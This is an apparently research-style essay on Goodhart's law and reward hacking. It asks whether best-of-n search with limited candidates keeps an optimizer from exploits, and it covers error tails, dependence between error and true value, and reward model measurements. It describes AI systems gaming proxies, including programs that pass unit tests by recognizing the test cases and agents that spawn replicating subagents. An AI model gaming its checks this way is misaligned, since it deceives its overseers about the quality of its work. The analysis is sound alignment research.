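# When limited search keeps an AI optimizer away from loopholes: the assumptions about tails and independence

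## The objection from limited search and the model behind it

Developers of AI systems can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they train a system, and choose among its outputs, using a score that stands in for what they want. The score may come from an automatic test or from a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. It is usually a fair guide but sometimes a bad one. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracked something well stops tracking it once people optimize for the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "overoptimization" for cases where further work on a metric has become ineffective or harmful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models as a shift of probability towards outputs that score well but are worse by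 the developers' actual standard.

A well-known argument for AI risk deals with the limiting case, where the optimizer has considered every option. A natural objection is that real optimizers look at few candidates and so will not come across the bizarre ones. This objection may well be right in some settings, but it depends on assumptions about how errors in the score are distributed and how the system gets its candidates.

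### The argument from extreme solutions

This argument is called "edge instantiation", and Eliezer Yudkowsky states it clearly in *Edge instantiation*, a page he last edited in 2016. He claims that for most goals we might formalize or teach, the highest-scoring option lies at an edge of the space of solutions and looks to us like a "weird extreme". His main example is Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score counts faces but doesn't fix their size, and more faces fit if each is smaller, so the highest score comes from making each one as small as possible. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained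 features to extreme values.

The argument is about the highest-scoring option, which is extreme for a systematic reason. Ambiguous instructions are a different problem. If the only trouble were that "smile" covers too many things, a system that picked one of them at random might well pick something harmless.

Patches do not obviously help. Suppose an agent is told to fill a cauldron and its score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the workshop. Its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, and it builds other agents to do the carrying. They then give full marks for four buckets and nothing extra for more. The agent can still raise its probability of full marks from 99.9% to 99.99% by replicating subagents that keep refilling the cauldron. Yudkowsky lists two assumptions behind this argument: maximizing processes do not automatically pick out what the designers meant,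 and human values are too complicated for anyone to specify in full.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no written objective for a general-purpose AI system captures what its developers intend. Under strong optimization, they say, the gap can widen until raising the score further makes the outcome worse. Because nobody can tell in advance where that point lies, they call for a principled limit on how far developers optimize such systems.

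The objection is that the argument so far concerns the maximum over all possible outputs, and no system searches all of them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of token sequences that a language model could produce in its setting at more than 10^2000 (a token is a word or a piece of one) and calls searching them all intractable. A system that writes a thousand answers and keeps the best has examined almost none of these sequences. If the disastrous answers are rare enough, the system will not find them.

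Yudkowsky accepts the premise that search is limited. A summary line on Arbital, the online reference work for which he wrote, reads "Maximization isn't possible for bounded agents". He also thinks the problem is much less severe for agents that are not advanced, and he lists "limited optimizers", which reliably find unextreme solutions, as a possible remedy. Maier and colleagues likewise consider the risk contained if optimization is limited. Both sides therefore accept that some limit on search would be enough, but they disagree about whether the limits that systems already have, because computation costs money, are the right kind. Yudkowsky gives two reasons for doubt. First, a system that behaves normally when it has few options may stop doing so when it has many more. Second, a system that optimizes only weakly overall may contain a stage that optimizes strongly. His example is a planner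 that accepts any good-enough plan but gets its suggestions from a subroutine that minimizes disk use as far as it can.

The objection also has a gap, because a system can miss the single highest-scoring option and still find other bad options with high scores. There is one maximum, or a few, but there may be a great many loopholes. Whether the system chooses a loophole depends on how common they are among the candidates it considers and how they rank against the others.

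### Selecting on a flawed score

A simple model makes the question tractable. A system draws n candidates from a proposal distribution, the probability distribution from which candidates come before any selection. Each candidate has a true value V, which is how good it is by the standard the designers care about, and a proxy score U, which is what the system can see. The error X is the difference between them, so

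U = V + X.

The system keeps the candidate with the highest U, a procedure called best-of-n. An exploit, or loophole, is a candidate with a high proxy score and low true value, so its error must be large. The exploit mass p is the probability that a single draw is an exploit.

The equation itself assumes nothing, since one can subtract V from any score U and call the remainder X. The assumptions are in the claims about how X behaves. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), who use the same equation in the forum post *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, concede that one might think this way of splitting a score is artificial, though they find it fairly natural themselves.

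If X is independent of V, its most important property is how quickly large errors become rare. Let F̄(x) be the probability that the error exceeds x. The error is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · F̄(x) grows without bound as x increases, for every positive t. This means that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. If it falls at least exponentially fast, the error is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and fewer than 1% of the draws at least 4 standard deviations above its mean are at least 5 above it. But if the probability of exceeding x is 1/x², 64% of the draws beyond 4 are also beyond 5, and 98% of the draws beyond 100 are also beyond 101. Far out in a heavy tail, a slightly larger error is almost as likely. Only the upper tail matters here, because errors that lower a candidate's score do not help it win.

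Not all optimization consists of drawing candidates and keeping one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the model itself so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. To say how far such a model has moved, researchers use the KL divergence between the new distribution P and the original distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. If a model that gave two answers equally often now gives one of them 90% of the time, its divergence from the original is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward during training, hoping to keep the model in the region where the reward model is accurate. Best-of-n also shifts the output distribution, so its strength can be measured in nats too.

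Now take a case in which everything goes well. Let V and X be independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let n be 1,000. Their sum U is normal with standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the expected winning score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since V and X have the same spread and enter the sum in the same way, each supplies half of it on average:

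E[V | U = u] = u/2.

The winner's expected true value is therefore about 2.3. The score overstates this by a factor of two, and a system that could measure V directly would have reached 3.24. But a candidate with a true value of 2.3 is still better than about 99% of the proposal distribution.

Selecting for a high score still favors high true value here because of the way normal probabilities fall off. A score of 4.6 can arise from a true value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 4.6. Both are rare, but the even split is about 200 times as probable. Under a normal distribution, one very large component is less probable than two moderately large ones with the same sum.

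More search also helps. The winner's expected true value is about 1.1 with 10 candidates, 1.8 with 100 and 3.4 with a million. With n candidates, the probability that the winner is worse than the average candidate is exactly 1/(n + 1), or about one in a thousand when n is 1,000. Under these assumptions, limiting search only lowers the winner's expected true value. The good outcome is due to the model's other assumptions, so it doesn't support the objection's claim that limited search protects us.

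### The objection in numbered form

We can now write the objection out with the assumptions it might use:

1. The system draws n candidates from a proposal distribution and outputs the one with the highest proxy score.
2. The error in the proxy score is light-tailed.
3. The error is independent of true value.
4. The draws are independent: the scores of earlier candidates have no influence on later ones.
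5. The proposal distribution rarely contains exploits; that is, p is very small.
6. The effective number of candidates is small. (This is the number of independent draws that would give the same selection pressure as the actual search.)
7. If 1 is true, and enough of 2–6 are true as well, then the output is safe.
8. Therefore, the output is safe.

A defender of the objection can draw on premises 2 to 6 without accepting them all. The case of the two normal variables assumed light tails, independent error and independent draws, but not rare exploits or a small n. Another defender could assume nothing about the shape of the error, but would need premises 4, 5 and 6. Suppose one draw in a million is an exploit and the system makes a thousand independent draws. The probability that any of them is an exploit is then at most one in a thousand, whatever the tails look like.

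Premise 6 states that real systems look at few options, but it supports no conclusion on its own. If half of all draws are exploits, even two candidates are too many. The number of outputs a system generates also doesn't determine the effective number of candidates. When the scores of earlier attempts guide later ones, a short search can achieve as much as a very long blind one, so premise 4 has to be stated separately.

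### Three meanings of "safe"

Premise 7 is the crux of the argument, and its use of "safe" is ambiguous. The word can mean at least three things in this setting, and premises that establish safety in one sense may not establish it in the others.

If a candidate's error is independent of its true value, the winner of a best-of-n search is on average no worse than a random draw from the proposal distribution. For any given error, a candidate with a higher true value has a higher score and so a better chance of winning, so selection can only raise the expected true value or leave it unchanged. Without independence, the winner can be worse than a random draw, even when the errors are well-behaved. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses best-of-n with bell-shaped error whose spread depends on a candidate's true value. As n grows, the winner's expected true value approaches the value at which the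 error has its widest spread, so best-of-n ends up worse than a random draw if the worst candidates have the noisiest scores.

A stricter definition of "safe" requires the winner's expected true value to keep rising with n. The two normal variables meet this definition. With other combinations of V and X, the winner's expected true value rises to a peak and then declines. The number of candidates at the peak is the turnover budget. A system past its turnover budget may still be far above the random average, so it can be safe in the weaker sense of doing no worse than chance even though each further candidate lowers the winner's expected true value. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Skalse and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimizing the proxy lowers expected performance under the true reward.

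Some of the literature instead measures the correlation between score and true value among the candidates that pass a high cutoff. This can mislead, because the correlation may fall while expected true value rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that with normally distributed error the correlation goes to zero, though very slowly, and they count this as a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe a case in which the correlation vanishes while the expected value of the goal goes to infinity, and they call it benign. In that case the score can no longer rank the very best candidates against one another, which is a loss but hardly a danger.

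Finally, "safe" can mean that the winner is not an exploit. This is a claim about individual outcomes, and a good average can hide exceptions. Suppose that 99 winners in 100 have a true value of 2.3 and the other has a true value of −50. The average is about 1.8, well above that of a random draw, but one selection in a hundred is a disaster. The argument from extreme solutions is about such disasters, which may need to happen only once. A good average therefore doesn't answer the argument unless it includes a realistic estimate of how bad the worst cases are and how often they win.

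### The dispute over the word "catastrophic"

The same ambiguity lies behind a disagreement about terminology. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases in which, in the limit of optimization, the proxy score grows without bound while expected true value returns to what it was before any selection. They prove that this can happen when errors are heavy-tailed.

A reader of *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, the post from which the paper grew, objected to the word "catastrophic". The reader wrote that an outcome as bad as not having optimized "isn't very bad; it's where we started from", and thought a catastrophe should be much worse than average, such as an AI using the atoms in our bodies for something else. The reader also worried that the label could lead a company such as OpenAI to take the theorems as proof that even the worst case does no harm, and carry on.

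The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for when a network completely loses its skill at one task as it learns another. Such a network does not become much worse than chance at the old task either. They also pointed out that they had assumed independence, under which true value cannot fall below the unselected average. Finally, they argued that the average may itself be bad. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then use RLHF to make it behave well. If true value returns to the starting point, the model is no more aligned than it was before RLHF. For a superintelligent system, they added, the right comparison might be a world put irreversibly into a random state.

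I think the commenter is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but the reply about the baseline is also persuasive. How bad it is to return to the average depends entirely on the proposal distribution. If a model's typical answers are already decent, a search that ends at the average has wasted some computation. But developers who were relying on the selection step to remove bad behaviour will get as much of it as they would have without selection.

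El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "catastrophic" in the sense the commenter wanted, for a case in which the expected value of the true goal falls to minus infinity as optimization on the measure increases. This happens even though the error has a mean of zero and the same finite variance at every value of the goal. The error must still depend on true value in some other way, because the fall could not happen if the two were independent. Thomas and Kwa say they looked for an assumption about dependence that would yield a result of this kind, but could not think of one that was simple enough. They also say that the failure in which a proxy stops tracking its goal in extreme conditions is probably more important overall than the one they modelled. Yudkowsky's argument describes that failure, so a proof that errors are light-tailed would not refute his argument wherever the errors depend on true value.

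## Light tails in the proxy's error

Under premise 2 of the objection, large errors in the proxy score become rare at least exponentially fast as their size increases. This was true in the example with two normal variables, and more search helped. But the example doesn't show which feature of the normal distribution made search helpful, or what happens when errors follow another distribution. Most of the theorems on this question also require premise 3, that error is independent of true value, so it is best to grant it for now.

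### What an extreme score reveals

Suppose candidates are either good (V = 1) or worthless (V = 0), half of them are good, and a particular candidate has a proxy score of 10. Its error is 9 if it is good and 10 if it is worthless. The score is therefore evidence that the candidate is good only to the extent that an error of 9 is more probable than an error of 10.

With standard normal error, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as probable as an error of 10, so the candidate is almost certainly good. A Laplace density falls exponentially on both sides of zero. With scale 1, an error of 9 is only 2.7 times as probable as an error of 10, and the ratio is the same at every higher score. The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped but heavy-tailed. With ν degrees of freedom, the probability of an error above x eventually falls like 1/x^ν, so a smaller ν means a heavier tail. With 3 degrees of freedom,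 the ratio is 1.5 at a score of 10 and approaches 1 as the score rises. The probability that the candidate is good is then as follows.

| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

In the last column, the probability rises with the score up to about 2.3, where it peaks at 76%, and then falls. It is lower for a candidate that scores 100 than for one that scores 2.

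*Whether or Where?* describes the mechanism as "explaining away". True value and error are rival explanations of the same score, so each extra unit of true value means one less unit of error. How much more probable the smaller error is depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls at that point. For standard normal error, the steepness at x is x, so the effect grows with the error. For Laplace error, it is constant. For Student-t error, it is roughly (ν + 1)/x, which approaches zero as the error grows, and the score then carries no information about which candidates are good.

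### Two theorems about high thresholds

Kwa and colleagues prove two general results about this mechanism. They model optimization here as a threshold, where the system accepts any candidate whose proxy score U is at least t, and study how E[V | U ≥ t] changes as t rises. They suggest this could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. Best-of-n behaves similarly, since the winning score also rises as n grows.

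The first theorem has four hypotheses:

1. V and X are independent.
2. V has a finite mean.
3. X is subexponential. That is, if X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of the error, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
4. V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p · F̄_V(t) / F̄_X(t) tends to 0.

It follows that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V]. At very high thresholds, selection achieves nothing.

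Under Hypothesis 3, when the sum of two errors is extreme, it is nearly always because one of them is extreme. This condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail, but the usual heavy-tailed distributions satisfy it, including the lognormal, anything that decays like a power of x, and tails that fall like e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1. Hypothesis 4 requires the tail of V to be sufficiently lighter than the error's. For example, if the error's tail falls like 1/t³, the tail of V must fall faster than 1/t⁴ by at least some small power of t. Some condition of this kind is necessary because, if true value had the heavier tail, an extreme score would usually be due to high true value rather than error. The proof also assumes that V has a density, though Kwa and colleagues suspect this is unnecessary.

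The proof considers three ways V + X can reach t. V and the error X can both be moderately large, but when the error is subexponential, this is much rarer than a single extreme error. V can come close to t alone, but its tail is too light for this to be likely. The third way is an ordinary V with an error of about t. At that distance, the error's tail is so flat that a slightly higher V gives a candidate almost no advantage, so accepted candidates have nearly the same true values as rejected ones.

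The second theorem also requires V and X to be independent and V to have a finite mean. In addition, V must have no upper bound, and the error's tail must satisfy

F̄_X(t + 1) / F̄_X(t) → 0.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to infinity. There is no condition on the tail of V.

For any level c, a candidate with V below c reaches the threshold t only if its error exceeds t − c, while a candidate with V above c + 1 reaches it whenever its error exceeds t − c − 1. Among accepted candidates, the odds of V being below c rather than above c + 1 are therefore at most a constant times F̄_X(t − c) / F̄_X(t − c − 1), which goes to zero as t grows. The share of accepted candidates with V below c therefore goes to zero too.

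Normal errors meet the tail condition because the share of draws beyond t that are also beyond t + 1 keeps falling as t rises. At t = 9 standard deviations, that share is below 0.01%.

### Errors that neither theorem covers

If the error is exponential with mean 1, then 1/e (about 37%) of the draws above t are also above t + 1, however large t is. Exponential error is light-tailed under the standard definition, but neither theorem covers it. The first requires subexponential error, and the second requires a tail lighter than any exponential. If V is standard normal and X is exponential with mean 1, the expected true value of accepted candidates tends to 1 as the acceptance threshold rises, which is above V's mean of 0. Light-tailed, independent error therefore does not guarantee that true value grows without limit as search increases.

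The second theorem also says nothing about cases in which V has a maximum, and in many tasks it does: no answer to an arithmetic problem is better than a correct one. *Whether or Where?* covers these cases with a single formula. Let λ be the limit, as errors become large, of the slope described above (the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls). If V is bounded and independent of X, then as the proxy score u grows,

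E[V | U = u] → E[V · e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

The right-hand side is an average of true values in which better candidates get more weight, and λ determines how much more. There are three possibilities:

- With normal error λ is infinite, and the limit is the best value that V can take.
- With Laplace error λ is one divided by the scale, and the limit is a plateau between the mean and the best value. For the good and worthless candidates with a scale of 1, this is the 73% in the table; halving the scale would raise it to 88%.
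- With Student-t error λ is zero, all candidates get equal weight, and the limit is the ordinary mean.

The expected true value of the best-of-n winner tends to the same limit as n grows. The formula requires that the error have a positive density whose logarithm is reasonably smooth, that λ exist, and that V have some probability of lying arbitrarily close to its maximum.

A stronger result, which doesn't involve limits, holds for normal and Laplace errors. Both have log-concave densities, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. With any such error, the winner's expected true value never falls as n increases, whatever the distribution of V. Conversely, for every error density that is not log-concave, there is some two-valued V for which the expected true value falls as the score rises over some range.

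Premise 2 is therefore weaker than a defender of the objection might want, because an error can be light-tailed without being log-concave. In the earlier example of good and worthless candidates, suppose the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, except that one candidate in a hundred, good or worthless, gets 5 extra points by accident. This error is independent of V and has a tail as light as a normal one. With 10 candidates, the winner is good about 95% of the time, because accidents are rare and the score is otherwise accurate. With about 140, the winner is good only 75% of the time, because there are usually one or two accidents and they may all have gone to worthless candidates. With 1,000, this rises to 99%, because some good candidate has almost certainly had an accident too. The limit theorems correctly predict that a large enough search succeeds in this example, but a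 moderate search does worse than either a very small or a very large one.

### How soon heavy tails do harm

Limit theorems can also mislead in the other direction. Student-t error sends the winner back to the mean as n grows without limit, but the objection is about systems that consider few candidates.

*Whether or Where?* tests this with simulations. The main set used a uniform V with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, six correlations between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95, and n up to 512, with 20,000 simulated candidate sets for each combination. A case counted as a downturn only if the fall from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear. With normal error, the winner's true value rose throughout, and with Laplace error there were no downturns. Student-t error produced downturns at all six correlations with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom. Ten degrees of freedom was at the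 transition, and 30 produced no downturns. Higher correlations made the downturns later and smaller but did not remove them.

Yet Student-t error with 30 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, so by the theorem the winner must eventually return to the mean. It does so very slowly. With ν degrees of freedom, the winning score among n draws grows roughly like n^(1/ν), and the information in a high score is inversely proportional to the score, so the winner's advantage over the mean eventually shrinks like n^(−1/ν). At n = 512 this factor is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom but 0.81 for 30. Reaching 0.08 with 30 degrees of freedom would take 512¹² candidates, or about 3 × 10³². No system will draw that many, so for practical purposes such an error is as good as a light-tailed one.

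With heavier tails, the turnover budget can be very small. When half of all candidates are good and the rest worthless, the budget is 5 for 1 degree of freedom, 11 for 3, and between 22 and 24 for 5, and it is almost the same whether the scale of the error is 1 or 3. After the peak, the chance that the winner is good declines slowly. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, it is 72% at n = 11, 66% at 100, 58% at 1,000 and 52% at 100,000, which is still slightly better than the 50% chance from a random draw.

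True value starts to decline at a larger search budget when it varies more than the error does. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with unbounded true values whose standard deviation was twice that of the error. With lognormal or Student-t error, true value began to decline at around 100 or 1,000 candidates in five of six combinations, and in the sixth it kept rising until near the top of the range. With error from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection did not noticeably raise true value at any n.

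So heavy-tailed errors need not hurt a small search. With these errors, unlike normal ones, a system that stops near its turnover budget does better than one that keeps searching. The objection is right to this extent that limited search protects.

By the same reasoning, a finite test can establish little about a tail. Suppose that errors are normal except in one draw in a million, when they come from a heavy-tailed distribution. *Whether or Where?* proves that any such mixture, however rare the heavy-tailed draws, eventually brings the winner's expected true value back to the mean as n grows. But at n = 1,000 those draws change that expected value by at most a thousandth of the range of V. A developer who measures best-of-n up to 1,000 and sees steady improvement has therefore learned almost nothing about n = 10 million. If the system will never go beyond 1,000, this ignorance is mostly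 harmless, unless a loss of a thousandth of the range of V would be a disaster.

### Measurements on real reward models

Early evidence that real errors are light-tailed was mildly encouraging. In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that were small for the time, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran an algorithm that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score, and it found only modest scores.

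These tests have two weaknesses apart from their age. A sample of 16,000 shows little about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the tests measured the proxy score U, whereas premise 2 is about the error X. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed score strong evidence of a light-tailed error, since the inference would fail only if heavy tails in V and X cancelled out. This is plausible. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true value, which should not happen if the error is light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle and prefer the explanation that independence fails. They do not rule out that a stronger search would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, have heavier-tailed errors than open ones.

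Newer work uses larger samples and separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) applied six reward models to sets of 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. For competition mathematics problems answered by the model Pythia-12B, they fitted the scores with distributions from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws. They judged the fit reasonable based on goodness-of-fit tests. But these distributions can have light, heavy or bounded tails, so a good fit does not by itself confirm premise 2.

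Yano and colleagues also found that wrong answers have lower scores on average but often a larger variance, which departs from independence. In their account, the outcome of best-of-n depends on whether right or wrong answers have the heavier upper tail. If right answers do, best-of-n can keep improving even though the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed. The 2024 tests examined the overall distribution of scores, which isn't enough to determine whether best-of-n will keep improving.

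The method in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does rely on the overall distribution, estimating the tail of the scores separately for each prompt. It selects much as best-of-n does when the tail is light, and more cautiously when the tail is heavy. Hsu, Lei and Chen report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, they first rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and they call the scores heavy-tailed when many responses are close to the maximum. Scores limited to that range cannot be heavy-tailed in the sense of premise 2. The estimates also describe the score rather than the error, so they do not test the premise.

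*Whether or Where?* compares the two approaches on 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, testing how well each predicts whether a cap on n would improve results on fresh data. The spread of the highest scores was a poor predictor, with an AUC of 0.36, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure that used correctness labels to check whether the top-scoring eighth of answers were better than average reached 0.98.

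In six of the 65 pairings the top eighth was worse than average, and all six involved the same programming task. Heavy tails can't explain this, because if error is independent of true value, high-scoring answers are on average at least as good as the rest, whether the tails are heavy or light. One of the six reward models was a 7-billion-parameter Starling, the same size as the Starling whose scores on ordinary text had looked light-tailed in 2024. On the programming task, choosing the higher-scoring of two answers was already worse than choosing at random, and with 32 candidates the share of correct answers had fallen by more than 16 percentage points.

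### Scores that can only pass or fail

Strictly speaking, no real reward model has heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a finite context window can receive only finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum. They therefore count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

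If developers squeeze the score into a fixed range to try to make premise 2 true, best-of-n still picks the same candidate as long as the order of the scores is preserved, because the winner depends only on that order. In reinforcement learning the size of the reward does matter, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward can prevent the failure they describe but can also introduce errors of its own. Their example is a stock-trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the reward, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

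The extreme case of a bounded score is a pass/fail test, such as running a program's unit tests or checking an answer against a key. Let U be 1 if the candidate passes and 0 if it fails, and let V be 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. The error can then only be −1, 0 or 1, so its tail is as light as possible and premise 2 is trivially true.

But an error of only 1 is enough for an exploit to score as high as the best honest solution. Suppose that 1% of a model's programs are correct and pass, 2% are exploits that pass by recognizing the test cases, and the rest fail. The system draws n programs and outputs one that passes, if there is one. The output is an exploit 2% of the time with one draw, about 18% with 10, and about 63% with 100. This rate levels off at two-thirds, the share of exploits among passing programs. Meanwhile, the probability that the output is correct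 rises from 1% to a third. The search is safe in the sense that its average true value is much higher than that of a random draw, but most of its outputs are exploits.

The theorems that favour light tails do not apply to a fallible pass/fail test, because they also assume that the error is independent of the true value. A correct program's error can only be 0 or −1, and an incorrect program's can only be 0 or 1. If error were independent of true value, both kinds of program would have the same distribution of errors, so every error would be 0 and the test would never be wrong.

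## Error that does not depend on true value

Errors on a continuous scale could in principle be independent of true value, unlike the errors of a fallible pass/fail test. But independence is a strong condition, and weaker conditions that sound similar do not protect a search.

### Independence, unbiasedness and zero correlation

The error X is independent of the true value V if its whole distribution is the same at every value of V. Good and bad candidates are then equally likely to get an error of any given size.

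An error X is unbiased if its average is zero at every true value, that is, E[X | V = v] = 0 for every v. An unbiased grader can still be precise about good work and erratic about bad work. Zero correlation is a weaker condition that requires only E[XV] = E[X] · E[V], which means the best straight-line prediction of X from V is flat. If variances are finite, an independent error with mean zero is unbiased and an unbiased error is uncorrelated with V, but neither converse holds.

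Zero correlation guarantees very little. Suppose a system draws from four equally common kinds of candidate:

| True value | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 10 | −17 | 4 | 3 |
| Proxy score | 7 | −18 | 5 | 6 |

The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with true value, and the score has a correlation of about 0.21 with true value. But the worst kind of candidate has the highest score, so a system that draws enough candidates will almost always choose one of that kind.

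Unbiasedness excludes this example, since the worst candidates always get an error of 10, but it allows errors that spread more widely at some values of V than at others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of a goal that falls to minus infinity shows that even a constant spread isn't enough.

### Normal errors with unequal spread

Suppose the error is normal with mean 0, but its standard deviation σ(v) depends on the candidate's true value v. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the probability density of a score u is then

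−u²/(2σ(v)²) + uv/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v).

A higher true value helps through the second term, which grows in proportion to u, while a wider spread helps through the first term, which involves u². When the score is high enough, the first term dominates, so the candidates most likely to have that score are those with the widest spread, even if their true value is low. *Whether or Where?* calls this "scale beats shift". The formal result assumes that true value is bounded, that σ is continuous and that a single true value has the widest spread. As n grows, the winner's expected true value tends to that value.

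The effect is strong in the previous section's example, where half the candidates are good (V = 1) and half are worthless (V = 0). With standard normal error for both groups, a candidate that scored 10 was almost certainly good. If the error instead has standard deviation 1 for good candidates and 1.5 for worthless ones, a candidate that scores 2 is good with probability 69%. That probability falls to 37% at a score of 4, 12% at 5, and less than one in 50 million at 10.

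The best-of-n winner is therefore good 65% of the time with 5 candidates, 45% with 100 and 21% with 1,000. With independent Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom, scale 1), the winner is still good 58% of the time with 1,000 candidates. So these normally distributed errors do more damage than the heavy-tailed ones, and they make the winner worse than a random draw, which no independent error can do.

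Dependence can also help. If the error had a wider spread among good candidates, a candidate with a high enough score would almost certainly be good. *Whether or Where?* simulates both directions, with true values distributed evenly between −√3 and √3. When the spread of the error increased with true value, the winner's expected true value was highest at the largest budget, 512 candidates, in all six cases. When the spread decreased with true value, the winner's expected true value showed a statistically clear decline at larger budgets in four of the six cases. The largest fall from the peak was 1.94, more than half the full range of true values. In one of the cases with a decline, the score's rank accuracy, which measures how well it orders candidates in general, was 0.83.

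Error can naturally depend on true value when a measurement is off by a random percentage. If U = V · (1 + ε) with ε normal, the spread of the error is proportional to the size of V. Selection then favours whichever extreme of V is further from zero. If that is the worst possible outcome, a long search ends up there.

### A counterexample and its limit

Kwa and colleagues say that obvious ways of weakening the independence assumption make their theorem false, and they give an example. Let the true value V be standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The score is therefore exact for the best and worst candidates and noisy for those in the middle. At every value of V, the error is unbiased and light-tailed.

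If the error had variance 4 at every value of V, the expected true value of a candidate with score u would be u/5, which grows without limit as u rises. In the example, the expected true value does not grow without limit. The paper gives 0 as the limit of E[V | U ≥ t] as t rises, but this appears to be a slip, because direct calculation gives 1.

When t is greater than 1, a candidate can reach the threshold in two ways. Its true value alone can exceed t, with a probability that falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), or it can have a middling true value and a large error. The error's standard deviation is 2, so the probability of the second case falls more slowly, roughly like e^(−t²/8). At high thresholds, nearly all accepted candidates are therefore middling ones with large errors.

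A middling candidate with true value v needs an error of at least t − v. Among accepted candidates, the density of V between −1 and 1 is therefore approximately proportional to

e^(−v²/2) · e^(−(t − v)²/8).

The part of this expression that depends on both t and v is e^(tv/4). As t rises, this factor gives more weight to larger v, so the accepted candidates concentrate near v = 1, the top of the interval. Their average converges slowly to 1, reaching about 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100. It does not tend to 0, because selection favours larger v even among the middling candidates.

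Even with the correction, light tails don't solve the problem, since true value stops growing whether the limit is 0 or 1. If the error were independent with variance 4, the average true value at t = 10 would be about 2.1. The only difference here is that the score is more accurate for candidates outside the middle range, which makes selection worse. Candidates with true values above 1 no longer get large positive errors, so middle-range candidates that do get them score higher.

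### When wrong answers overtake right ones

The same mechanism gives an estimate of when search goes wrong on problems with checkable answers. Yano and colleagues assume that the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, then as the number of candidates grows, the difference in spread comes to matter more than the difference in means.

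The largest of n standard normal draws is about √(2 log n) when n is large. Leaving aside the shares of right and wrong answers, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when

μ_c + σ_c · √(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w · √(2 log n).

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1, a difference in spread of 0.5 gives an n* of about 7, a difference of 0.3 gives 260, and a difference of 0.2 gives 270,000. The exponential makes the estimate sensitive to small measurement errors. A developer who measures the difference in spread as 0.2 when it is really 0.25 will expect a crossover at 270,000 candidates, but the formula gives 3,000 for the real difference.

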